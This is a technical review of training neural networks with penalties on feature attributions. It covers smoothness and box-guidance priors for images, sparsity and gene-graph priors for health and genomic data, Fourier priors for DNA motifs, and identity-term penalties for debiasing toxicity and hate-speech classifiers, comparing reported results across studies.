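All 18 benchmarks test how well a method explains a finished model, so they provide little evidence about how it behaves as a training target. In a smaller but more relevant test, Erion and colleagues (2021) penalized a model's attribution to one of two correlated features and measured how quickly training removed the dependence. The convergence time was 0.150 for expected gradients, 0.250 for plain gradients and 0.989 for integrated gradients. Using more than one sample increased the total number of gradient evaluations that training needed. Their image, gene-expression and health experiments compare the penalties on more realistic tasks.

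An independent evaluation of single samples was less favorable. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) point out that one sample does not satisfy completeness, which holds only for the average. They ran similar tests on AlexNet, an older image network, but blurred pixels instead of masking them. On the "keep positive" test, integrated gradients with 128 steps scored 7.57, one-sample expected gradients 4.92, plain gradients 3.62 and random attributions 3.68. When they blurred the pixels ranked most important first, where a lower score is better, one sample did worse than plain gradients (13.8 against 11.8) and barely better than random (14.1).

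These tests also concern individual explanations, for which nobody recommends a single sample. Hesse and colleagues' training result is more relevant. They repeated the sparsity experiment on health records with different numbers of references and found that more references improved predictions. Expected gradients needed about 32 references to match their proposed method. They had tuned λ for a single reference and kept it fixed, which if anything favoured the single-reference version. If the variance argument is right, a sparsity prior should have this kind of difficulty with few references, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

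Their own method avoids sampling by removing the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, from networks built out of ReLUs and similar units. Doubling the input then exactly doubles the output, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input. One gradient, multiplied by the input, therefore gives the exact integrated gradients with a reference of zero. Removing the bias terms lowered top-5 accuracy on ImageNet (how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses) by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points in three standard networks. When the same networks kept their bias terms, multiplying one gradient by the input gave results that differed from integrated gradients by 79% to 98% on average.

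### What zero attribution means depends on the reference

Both methods multiply the gradient by the difference between the feature and its reference value, so the attribution is zero when the two values are equal, no matter how the model uses the feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. If the reference is all zeros, integrated gradients assign blood sugar no importance in the prediction that this patient is at high risk. If the reference is a black image, they assign no importance to black pixels, even when the object is black.

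In training, this blind spot weakens the penalty for some examples. In Decoy MNIST, the square's brightness is 255 for a zero and 30 for a nine. With a black reference and the same average gradient along the line, the squared penalty on the square would be about 72 times as large for the zero as for the nine. The input-gradient penalty lacks this factor and would be the same for both. Integrated gradients therefore fix the saturation problem but introduce a smaller one, because they under-penalize features near the reference value.

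When the references come from the training set, no single value is exempt from the penalty in this way. Zero attribution now means that the feature does not, on average, move this output away from the outputs for the rest of the data. The absence of a feature can then receive an attribution. In the skin-cancer archive, a classifier that uses the coloured patch would score an image without one as less likely to be benign than the average image, and expected gradients would assign some of that difference to the place where other images have the patch. A mask drawn only around visible patches would leave that attribution unpenalized.

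When references are drawn from the data, the penalty acts on gradients at points that blend two inputs. A blend of two photographs may look unlike any image the model receives in use. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also reports that expected gradients often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background. If that happens during training, a penalty on the background would act most strongly on a dependence that is partly an artefact of the method, and the model might lose accuracy without relying any less on the background.

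A developer can also restrict the references to a subgroup. Erion and colleagues suggest explaining an 80-year-old patient's risk of death relative to other 80-year-olds, so that age isn't trivially the most important feature. This is sensible for explaining a prediction, but it would disable a penalty meant to stop a model from using age. Every reference would have the same age as the patient, so the age difference would be zero in every sample, and the penalty would stay at zero however heavily the model relied on age.

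## How is domain knowledge written as a prior for images, tables and genomes?

The mask in the 2017 loss marks individual features that should not matter, such as one pixel in one image. Much of what specialists know can't be expressed this way. For example, a biologist may know that two genes work together without knowing whether either affects the response to a drug. To use such knowledge, researchers have written penalties that compare attributions with one another, with a rough region, or with a value that a second model predicts.

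### Neighbouring pixels should count alike

Objects in photographs cover patches of adjacent pixels, so Erion and colleagues assumed that neighbouring pixels should have similar effects on a classifier's output. Their penalty adds up the differences between adjacent attributions:

Ω = Σ (|φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ|)

Here φᵢ,ⱼ is the expected-gradients attribution of the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum covers every pixel of every training image. This quantity is the total variation of the attribution map. A row of attributions 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. A sharp edge adds no more to the penalty than a gradual rise of the same height, so the penalty still allows clear outlines.

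Halving every attribution would halve the total variation without changing which pixels matter most. Erion and colleagues therefore divided each attribution map by its standard deviation before computing the penalty.

A 2021 study trained VGG16 from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The study tested 20 strengths of the attribution penalty and kept the one that gave the smoothest attributions while leaving test accuracy within 10% of the unpenalized network's. Accuracy on clean images fell from 0.93 to 0.85. But on test images with heavy random noise, the penalized network was more than twice as accurate as the unpenalized one. It also did better than a network with the same penalty on its input gradients.

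With a stricter limit of 1%, accuracy fell only to 0.925, but robustness improved only slightly, and the input-gradient version also gave a modest gain. The large gain in robustness therefore came only with the large loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, fine-tuning a pretrained VGG16 with the penalty for one epoch (one pass through the training data) lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 69.9%. Another quarter of an epoch at twice the strength lowered it to 67.4%.

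Generic smoothing could explain the robustness. Suppose two neighbouring pixels receive independent noise of variance 1 and the output is a weighted sum of them. The output noise has a variance of 1 with weights of 1 and 0, but only 0.5 with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, because the two errors partly cancel. A network that spreads its reliance over neighbouring pixels would therefore resist noise even if it had learned nothing new about objects. A network trained on noisy images would have been a useful comparison, but the experiments compared the prior only with no penalty and with the gradient version.

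This prior requires no image annotations because it expresses a belief about photographs in general. It works poorly when the decisive detail is narrow. In an X-ray with a hairline fracture, for example, the penalty would push the network to give the surrounding bone an attribution similar to the fracture's, or to give the fracture less.

### The evidence should lie inside a box

A box drawn around an object gives information about that particular image, and drawing it takes much less work than tracing the object's outline. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways to turn boxes into a penalty. All four rescale the attributions or use only their proportions, so a network can't lower the penalty just by shrinking every attribution.

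The table shows the four losses for a made-up image of eight pixels. The box covers four pixels, two of which belong to the object. In the "object" map, the object's pixels have an attribution of 1, the rest of the box 0.1, and everything outside the box 0. Of the other two maps, one gives 1 to every pixel in the box and the other gives 1 to every pixel in the image. Lower losses are better.

| Loss | What it computes | Object | Whole box | Whole image |
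|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Average gap between the map and the box | 0.23 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Average of −log(attribution) inside the box | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| RRR* (adapted from the 2017 loss) | Sum of squared attributions outside the box | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Energy | Minus the share of positive attribution inside the box | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

L1 and cross-entropy favour attributions that fill the whole box, although a box around a bicycle also contains the road behind its wheels. Cross-entropy does not penalize attributions outside the box. RRR* and Energy penalize only attributions outside the box, so they don't constrain which pixels inside it the network uses.

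Rao and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs in which one image can have several labels. They measured classification with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They measured localization by the share of positive attribution inside the boxes (the EPG score) and the overlap between the boxes and the highlighted area.

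The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between EPG and F1 on both datasets, and L1 generally gave the best overlap. Both results follow partly from how the losses are defined, because the Energy loss is the EPG score with its sign reversed and L1 pushes the map to match the box. A check on VOC images with exact object outlines is more informative. Within the boxes, networks trained with the Energy loss placed more of their attribution on the object itself than networks trained with L1 did.

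The choice of network also mattered. With attributions guided at the input image on VOC, a B-cos network reached an EPG score of 71.7% and an F1 score of 79.4%, compared with 55.8% and 69.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. B-cos networks compute their output through weights that training aligns with the input, so each pixel's contribution can be read from the computation.

Some guided networks classified slightly better. One version of ResNet-50 gained 7.2 percentage points in EPG and 1.4 in F1. More often, networks lost some accuracy as their attributions became better placed. The test photographs resemble the training photographs, so a person nearby is useful evidence of a bicycle in both, and a network that ignores the person loses that evidence. Better-placed attributions also don't reliably indicate better generalization, as some medical studies have found.

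Guidance can also act on a layer inside the network, where each position summarizes a patch of the image. This saves time because training doesn't have to compute attributions back to the pixels. For B-cos networks, training was 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0 times as fast with guidance at three successively deeper intermediate layers, and 2.1 times as fast with guidance at the final layer. Guidance at the intermediate layers often improved the pixel-level maps almost as much as guiding those maps directly.

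Annotating only 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs) with bounding boxes raised EPG by up to 23 points, while F1 fell by 0.3. Annotating 10% of the images worked about as well as annotating all of them.

To test the effect of careless annotation, Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. Results hardly changed with the Energy loss but became much worse with L1 as the boxes grew. Enlarged boxes contain more background, and L1 pushes the network to highlight it, whereas the Energy loss just doesn't penalize the network for doing so. The test covers only boxes that are too large. A box that cuts off a bird's head or surrounds the wrong animal would penalize the correct evidence under either loss.

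The clearest evidence that boxes change which parts of an image a network uses comes from Waterbirds-100. As in the earlier bird example, the background always matches the bird in the training images, but either bird can appear against either background in the test images. B-cos networks trained without boxes correctly classified 43.4% of waterbirds on land. Adding boxes to 1% of the training images raised this to 56.1% with the Energy loss and 51.1% with L1.

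The researchers then reversed the mask, marked everything outside the box as relevant, and scored the network on whether it identified the background. Bird and background always agree in the training images, so the two tasks have the same training labels and differ only in the mask. The unguided networks classified 43.4% of the waterbirds on land by the bird and the other 56.6% by the background. The reversed mask raised the background share to 62.8% with the Energy loss. Generic smoothing cannot explain why each mask improved accuracy on its own task, because smoothing would have the same effect whichever region was marked. But the change was moderate, and even with the correct mask and the better loss, networks misclassified about 44% of waterbirds on land.

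### A few measurements should decide a patient's risk

For tables, Erion and colleagues tested the Gini prior, which favours models that depend on few features. The more common way to get a sparse model is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, but it doesn't always favour the model that uses fewer features. In a model with 100 features, one weight of 1 and 99 weights of zero give a penalty of 1, while 100 weights of 0.005 give a penalty of only 0.5. The Gini coefficient of the weights is 0.99 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a prior based on it strongly favours the first.

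The test used NHANES I, a health survey from the 1970s, with 13,000 patients and 35 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Splitting categories into separate columns gave each patient 118 features. A small network with hidden layers of 512, 128 and 32 units predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years later. The researchers trained it on only 100 patients and used another 100 to choose the penalty strength. They drew 200 such samples and tested each network on all the remaining patients.

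The Gini prior gave more accurate predictions and sparser models than training with no penalty, L1, L2, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and several other methods. It also did better than a Gini penalty on input gradients and an L1 penalty on expected gradients, so both the Gini penalty and expected gradients contributed to the improvement.

The Gini prior's advantage was more consistent over the unpenalized network than over L1 on all the weights, the strongest established competitor. Against L1, the reported t-statistic was 4.3 over 200 paired samples, so the average advantage was about 0.3 standard deviations of the paired differences. If those differences follow a bell curve, the Gini prior did better in roughly 62% of samples. Against the unpenalized network, the t-statistic was 22.2, which under the same assumption means it did better in roughly 94%.

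This prior uses no medical knowledge and could be applied unchanged to loan applications. Most of its advantage over an unpenalized network therefore probably comes from the general benefit of a good penalty when a model has more features than patients. If survival depended on many measurements that each contributed a little, the prior would push the model to discard useful ones. Choosing λ on held-out patients offers some protection, though 100 patients give a noisy signal.

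### Genes that work together should matter alike

Biologists have recorded many interactions between genes as a graph, in which a weight Wᵢⱼ expresses how strong or how probable the interaction between genes i and j is. Erion and colleagues turned the graph into a penalty:

Ω = Σ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)² = φ̄ᵀ L φ̄

The sum counts each pair of genes once, and φ̄ᵢ is the average size of gene i's attribution over the dataset. The matrix L, the graph Laplacian, has each gene's total connection weight on its diagonal and −Wᵢⱼ elsewhere. Two genes joined by a weight of 1 add 0.64 to the penalty if their average attributions are 0.9 and 0.1, and nothing if both are 0.5. A pair of unconnected genes adds nothing, whatever their attributions. The penalty can therefore spread importance across related genes without anyone specifying which groups matter.

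The task was to predict how well 145 cancer drugs would kill tumour cells from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a blood cancer. The data contained 30,816 drug-patient pairs from only 218 patients, and the researchers kept all of a patient's samples in the same split. They took the graph from HumanBase, a public database of gene interactions in specific tissues. They first trained a network with two hidden layers (512 and 256 units) on the ordinary loss, then fine-tuned it for five epochs, alternating between that loss and the graph penalty.

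Over ten retrainings, the prior significantly improved R², the share of variation in drug response that the model explains (t = 3.59, p = 0.002). Several controls bear on the cause:

- With a random graph that had the same number of connections, the result did not differ significantly from that of an ordinary network (p = 0.23).
- Five extra epochs without the penalty made no significant difference (p = 0.76).
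- The same graph penalty on input gradients did not significantly help.
- A graph convolutional network, which builds the graph into its architecture, did worse than the prior (p = 0.004).

The random graph is the most useful of these controls because it also smooths attributions, but between the wrong genes. If any smoothing were enough, the random graph should have helped too. The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers tested the random graph against no prior, not directly against the real graph. The ten retrainings also used the same split of patients, with about 44 in the test set, so the p-values reflect variation in training, not variation between groups of patients.

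Erion and colleagues also report that the most important genes in the penalized network belonged to about 150 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence than the improved predictions because, as they acknowledge, an ordinary network may use one gene from each correlated group, while the prior makes a network spread credit over the group. Spreading credit would produce a longer list of pathways even if the predictions had not improved.

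If the graph is wrong, it ties an informative gene to uninformative neighbours. Even a correct graph can mislead, since two genes may interact while only one varies between patients in a way that affects their response to the drug.

### Learning the prior from descriptions of the features

A graph prior still requires a researcher to decide that connected genes should have similar attributions. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, removed that decision. Their method starts from a table M that describes each feature. For a gene, the description might include how often it mutates in AML and how many other genes it interacts with. A second network g reads the description and predicts how important the gene should be. Training minimizes:

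ordinary loss + λ Σ ‖Φ(θ, x) − g(M)‖₁

The last term adds up the absolute differences between the prediction network's attributions and the importances that g predicts. Training alternates between one step for the prediction network and one for g. The biologist supplies the descriptions, and g learns from the data which of them are associated with importance. g predicts one importance per gene for all patients, which suits tables better than photographs, where the same pixel can show different things in different images.

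Weinberger and colleagues tested the method on two problems with many genes and few samples. In the first, they predicted levels of amyloid-β, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, from 12,326 genes in 1,742 samples. In the second, they predicted the response of 217 AML patients to the drug dasatinib. The prediction networks had hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. The table gives the mean squared error and its standard error over five splits of the data.

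| Model | Alzheimer's | Leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.938 ± 0.106 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 0.75 ± 0.14 | 0.871 ± 0.075 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.838 ± 0.070 |
| Descriptions as extra inputs | 1.059 ± 0.24 | 1.158 ± 0.117 |
| Learned prior, random descriptions | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.915 ± 0.079 |
| Learned prior, real descriptions | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.786 ± 0.065 |

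The learned prior had the lowest error on both problems, but an ordinary L1 penalty achieved about two thirds of the same reduction in error on the leukaemia data and about a third on the Alzheimer's data. The standard errors are large compared with the remaining differences between the two methods, and five splits are too few to tell whether those differences are real.

Replacing the descriptions with random numbers removed the benefit but did little harm. The second network can't find a pattern in random numbers, so it probably predicts similar importance for every gene, and the penalty then acts as a weak general constraint. Misleading descriptions could do more damage than random ones. The second network learns from the first network's attributions, so if the first relies on heavily studied genes with many recorded interactions, the second can learn that pattern and reinforce it. In the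 leukaemia experiment, the number of interactions had the largest effect on predicted importance. Weinberger and colleagues interpreted this as agreement with existing biology, since other researchers already suspected that highly connected genes drive cancer.

### Attributions on DNA should come in runs

Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on and off by binding to motifs, which are short DNA patterns of about 6 to 20 bases (DNA letters). Biologists train networks to predict where a factor binds and use attributions to find the motifs responsible. If a network has learned the motifs, its attributions should rise and fall over runs of several bases. If they jump from one base to the next, the network has more likely fitted noise.

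Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, wrote this belief in terms of frequencies. The Fourier transform expresses any sequence of numbers as a sum of waves, where wave i completes i cycles over the length of the sequence. In a sequence of 1,000 bases, wave 143 repeats about every 7 bases, and higher waves repeat faster. The penalty is:

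Ω = 1 − Σ wᵢ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the size of wave i in the slightly smoothed attributions, scaled so that the sizes add up to 1. The weight wᵢ is 1 up to a cutoff T, which the researchers chose on the assumption that no motif is shorter than 6 or 7 bases. Above the cutoff, wᵢ = 1/(1 + (i − T)^0.2), which is 1/2 for the first wave above T, 1/3 for the 32nd and 1/4 for the 243rd. Attributions made up only of slow waves have a penalty of zero. A spike on a single base contains all the waves in equal amounts, so with T = 143 its penalty would be about 0.5 before smoothing. Moving a motif along the sequence hardly changes the sizes of the waves, so it hardly changes the penalty.

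The experiments covered four datasets and two kinds of convolutional network. Binary networks predict whether a transcription factor binds somewhere in a sequence, and profile networks predict the strength of the binding signal at each base. Tseng and colleagues applied the penalty to input gradients during training, but evaluated the results with a different attribution method, DeepSHAP, which compares each sequence with shuffled versions of itself.

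Networks trained from different random starting points produced more similar attributions when training included the penalty. The similarity score for pairs of attribution tracks rose from 95.6 to 134.3 for binary networks for the factor SPI1, and it rose in all eight combinations of dataset and network type. The gain was often larger between a network trained on all the data and one trained on 1% of it. For SPI1 profile networks, that similarity rose from 77.6 to 233.1.

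Removing noise from two attribution tracks can make them agree more without making them more correct, so motif recovery is the better test. When a profile network was trained with the penalty on the factors Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2, its attributions showed two known Nanog motifs that did not appear without the penalty. The share of its attribution that fell on binding sites from an independent, more precise experiment rose from 69% to 79%. On artificial sequences, where the researchers had placed the motifs themselves, the share of attribution on motifs rose from 22% to 66%. However, for binary networks on the two more complex datasets, some measures of overlap with binding sites fell slightly. Tseng and colleagues argue that these networks correctly used secondary motifs outside the main sites.

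The penalty raised test accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points when the researchers compared the best of 30 networks with and without it. An ordinary L2 penalty on the weights improved SPI1 predictions more, but the attributions then matched binding sites worse than with no penalty. Generic regularization could therefore explain the gain in accuracy but not the cleaner motifs. NeurIPS (2020) accepted the paper and published its peer reviews, in which one reviewer insisted that the paper state openly that networks trained with the penalty predicted less well than those trained with traditional regularization.

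The Fourier prior also did better than Erion and colleagues' smoothness and sparsity priors on SPI1. After tuning, validation loss was 0.268 for smoothness, 0.269 for sparsity and 0.262 for the Fourier prior, which also matched binding sites best. The other two priors suit DNA poorly. The smoothness prior penalizes the rise and fall in attribution at the edges of every motif, so the penalty is lower when the model finds fewer motifs. The sparsity penalty is lowest when a single base has all the attribution.

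The NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that the Fourier prior does not always match the biology. RNA-binding proteins may recognize patterns shorter than the cutoff, and the penalty would then suppress real signals. A motif can also contain one wrong base that weakens binding. Correct attributions would dip sharply at that base, which the penalty treats as noise.

All the evidence on motifs comes from attributions, even when the question is whether a network relies on a feature. In one simulation, the researchers made the share of the letters G and C in the background predict binding, and reported that penalized networks were less prone to use this shortcut. They measured its use by the attributions to background letters, without changing those letters to see whether the predictions changed.

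More recent genomics research has focused on the quality of attributions in models trained without such priors. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, address the noise by correcting the attributions instead of changing the training. *Position* (2026) argues that genomics must stop judging interpretability methods by anecdote, and describes a field that mostly explains its models after training. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, judge these methods more strictly. They trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people, and added artificial variants whose effects they knew. This let them measure separately how many true effects an attribution method finds, how many false ones it reports, and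 how stable its results are. The same design would show whether a prior that makes attributions more stable also makes them more accurate.

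## Can penalizing attributions to identity terms reduce bias in text classifiers?

In text, a developer can often mark an unwanted feature with just a list of words. The best-studied case is the classifier that flags toxic comments for moderators. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained one that gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 0.085. Integrated gradients attributed most of the first score to the word "gay".

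The bias comes from the training comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, counted identity terms (words that name a group of people, for example by religion, race or sexuality) in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about one comment in ten was toxic, nearly 60% of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of abuse would therefore be right about most of those comments, but it would flag many harmless comments on a forum where gay people discuss their lives.

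### A target of zero for each listed word

Liu and Avci added a squared distance to the ordinary loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the integrated-gradients attribution of the i-th word to the toxic class, and tᵢ is its target. The target is 0 for identity terms on a list. For every other word, the target equals the attribution, so the word adds nothing to the penalty. The network represents each word by 128 numbers, and the word's attribution is the sum of their attributions. This avoids a difficulty with the 2017 loss, which required someone to decide whether each individual number should matter.

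They trained a small convolutional network, which reads runs of two to four words, on 95,692 Wikipedia comments and averaged the results over five runs. Training took 30 minutes instead of one minute because each attribution needs 50 gradient evaluations. They set the penalty weight, λ, to one million. With this weight, an attribution of 0.001 to an identity term adds 1 to the loss, more than the 0.69 cross-entropy of a 50–50 guess, so the penalty nearly prohibits attribution to these terms.

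With the penalty, the mean attribution of "gay" on the test comments fell from 0.272 to 0.000. "I am gay" scored 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144. These scores are more informative than the drop in attribution because they measure how much the network relies on the word. The network's internal representation of "gay" also changed. Its nearest neighbours were swear words in the ordinary network, but in the penalized network the nearest was the token that fills empty positions in short comments, as if the word had almost no meaning.

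### Measuring the gaps between groups

To test many terms at once, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates such as "I am ___" (not toxic) and "I hate all ___" (toxic) and put each identity term into every template. All terms then appear in the same contexts, so any difference in error rates comes from the terms.

A classifier's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sentences that it flags, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic sentences that it misses. Two measures add up how far each term t departs from the overall rate:

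False-positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False-negative equality difference = Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

Suppose a classifier flags 40% of the harmless sentences about one group and 10% of those about each of two others. The overall rate is 20%, so the false-positive difference is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. This sum grows with the number of identity terms and depends on the classifier's flagging threshold.

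A classifier that flags every sentence has no gaps, so the gap measures are reported with one that reflects accuracy. This is usually AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The table gives Liu and Avci's results for these measures on the templates, along with accuracy and F1 on real comments.

| Training | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Accuracy, real comments | F1, real comments |
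|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 | 0.955 | 0.728 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 | 0.957 | 0.739 |
| Identity terms replaced by one token | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.939 | 0.607 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.958 | 0.752 |
| Ordinary, then two epochs with the penalty | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.955 | 0.720 |

The penalty nearly eliminated both gaps without reducing accuracy on real comments. The last row suggests that a developer can also reduce bias in a classifier that is already trained, with fairly little effort.

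The effect on real comments that contain identity terms was much smaller. False positives fell from 11 to 8 per 1,000 such comments, and missed toxic comments rose from 57 to 58. The templates may exaggerate the practical benefit because they are short sentences that give the classifier little to use besides the identity term.

The ordinary network was also a weak starting point. Dixon and colleagues' unpenalized networks averaged an AUC of 0.952 on their templates, the same as Liu and Avci reached with the penalty, although the two groups trained different networks. Dixon and colleagues then added to the training data 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, each containing terms from among the terms most affected. AUC rose to 0.960, the false-positive gap fell by 29% and the false-negative gap fell by 16%. On these measures, the extra data removed much less of the gap than the penalty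 did.

### Replacing every identity term with the same token

The simple alternative in the table doesn't need attributions. It replaces every listed term with one special token before training and testing. "I am gay" and "I am straight" then become the same input, so the gaps are necessarily zero.

In Liu and Avci's experiment, replacing the identity terms lowered F1 on real comments from 0.728 to 0.607. They suggest that merging all the terms made it harder for the network to learn from context. But Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found no such drop in performance. They also trained convolutional networks on Wikipedia comments, and AUC on the test set stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 whether or not they replaced the terms. The penalty's advantage on real comments may therefore be partly due to how Liu and Avci implemented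 the replacement.

Replacing identity terms with a shared token has a second weakness, which the gap measures can't detect. Garg and colleagues' ordinary network scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. After replacement, both scored 0.61. The shared token still appears unusually often in toxic comments, so it mildly raises the toxicity score, and the two scores match partly because the network now rates the second sentence as toxic. Liu and Avci's penalty pushes the term's own contribution to zero, and both of their example sentences scored near 0.14.

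Garg and colleagues reached almost the same scores without attributions, with both "Some people are" sentences scoring 0.14. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, copies a comment, swaps in a different identity term, and penalizes the difference between the network's raw scores for the two versions. The penalty acts directly on the network's reliance on identity terms, at least for the swaps the developer thinks of.

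### A target of one for abusive words

Liu and Avci also used their loss in the opposite direction, to teach a network which words should matter when training data is scarce. They gave listed abusive words a target attribution of 1 and cut the training set to as little as 1%, or about 957 comments, roughly 93 of them toxic. With 5% of the data, the mean attribution of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462. The penalized networks were much more accurate than ordinary ones at 1% and 5%, but the advantage shrank as the ordinary networks got enough comments to learn the words without the penalty.

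When there were few training comments, a simple rule that flags any comment containing a listed word outperformed both kinds of network.

A target of 1, unlike a target of 0, also conflicts with completeness. If a comment contains two listed words, their targets add up to 2, but a probability can't rise by more than 1, so the other words would need attributions totaling about −1.

### Phrase-level explanations and a test on news articles

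Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, applied the idea to BERT, a pretrained language model that many researchers then used for classification. Their attribution method, sampling and occlusion, estimates what a word contributes across many contexts. A language model rewrites the neighbouring words several times. For each version, a program compares the classifier's hate score s with the word present and with the word blanked out, and the attribution is the average difference:

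φ(w) = E[s(x) − s(x without w)]

The penalty is α Σ φ(w)² over the listed group names, where α is the penalty strength. Plain occlusion, a version that needs less compute, skips the rewriting and blanks out the word only in the original sentence.

The rewriting matters because hate speech usually depends on a combination of words. Suppose neither a group name nor an insult changes the score alone, but together they raise it by 4. In a sentence with both, plain occlusion gives the group name an attribution of 4 and a squared penalty of 16. If only one rewritten context in 20 contains an insult, sampling and occlusion gives the group name an attribution of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.04. The classifier can then keep using the combination with almost no penalty. Integrated gradients would split the 4 evenly between the two words if the model simply multiplies their inputs, so a penalty like Liu and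 Avci's would still discourage the combination.

Kennedy and colleagues trained classifiers on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on 7,896 sentences from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. They took 25 group names from the words that a linear classifier weighted most heavily. To count false alarms, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing those names and assumed that none was hate speech, so accuracy on the articles is the share that the classifier does not flag.

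In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) later repeated most of the experiment using the original code. The table compares the two sets of results, in percent, for classifiers trained on Gab.

| Training | F1 on Gab, Kennedy and colleagues | News accuracy, Kennedy and colleagues | F1 on Gab, Purohit and colleagues | News accuracy, Purohit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
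| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Group names removed from the text | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

In the original experiment, the stronger penalty cut false alarms on news from 22% to 10%, about as much as removing the names did. The model trained with this penalty also caught 69% of the hate speech on Gab, compared with 60% for removal. No setting was best on both tests, since the weaker penalty gave a higher F1 on Gab than the stronger one but lower accuracy on news.

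The repetition supports the first half of that result better than the second. Sampling and occlusion again had the highest F1 on Gab, but it produced many more false alarms on news than word removal did. For classifiers trained on Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues reported that the stronger penalty raised news accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4%, but Purohit and colleagues found a fall from 91.9% to 90.9%, well within the variation between runs.

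### Words that are not on the list

These tests use the same terms that the penalty covers. Kennedy and colleagues chose news articles that contained the listed names. Liu and Avci's templates probably contain only listed terms too, because token replacement would be unlikely to produce gaps of exactly 0.00 if it had missed some terms. A method could therefore pass both tests without reducing bias against a group whose terms the developer left off the list.

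Garg and colleagues listed 35 identity terms and held out 12. On harmless comments, they measured the average change in toxicity score when one identity term replaced another. Token replacement reduced this change from 0.140 to zero for listed terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.090 for held-out terms. Logit pairing at its strongest setting did slightly better on the held-out terms, at 0.076.

An incomplete list of identity terms may even do harm. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tested Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on an English dataset for detecting misogyny. They calculated AUC on the template sentences for each of 12 identity terms, then averaged the results. Ordinary BERT scored 71.0%, the penalty with the full list 78.1%, and the penalty with some terms missing from the list 68.6%. F1 for hateful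 texts in the real test set fell from 70.2% to 60.5% with the full list and to 43.7% with the incomplete one.

Attanasio and colleagues compared the penalty with their own method, which needs no list of identity terms and trains the network to spread its attention over more of the sentence. They may not have tuned the penalty as carefully as their own method. Still, F1 fell sharply even with a complete list, in contrast to the results on Gab, which suggests that the penalty does not transfer easily to a dataset where nearly every text concerns the same group.

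Penalizing attributions to listed terms may also affect related words. In Kennedy and colleagues' penalized classifier, "mosques" and "muhammad" fell by 260 and 635 places in the ranking of words by average attribution, though neither was on the list. But attributions don't measure how much the classifier relies on a word. A correlated word can instead take over the role of the listed one. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". If the list contains only the names of the groups, a classifier can still react to "temple".

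### When a group's name should matter

Setting the target attribution to zero is appropriate only if the group's name is never evidence of abuse, but in some comments it is. "That's so gay" is a common insult, and replacing "gay" with "straight" would not produce another one. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their penalty makes a classifier disregard an identity term even when the term itself is used as an insult.

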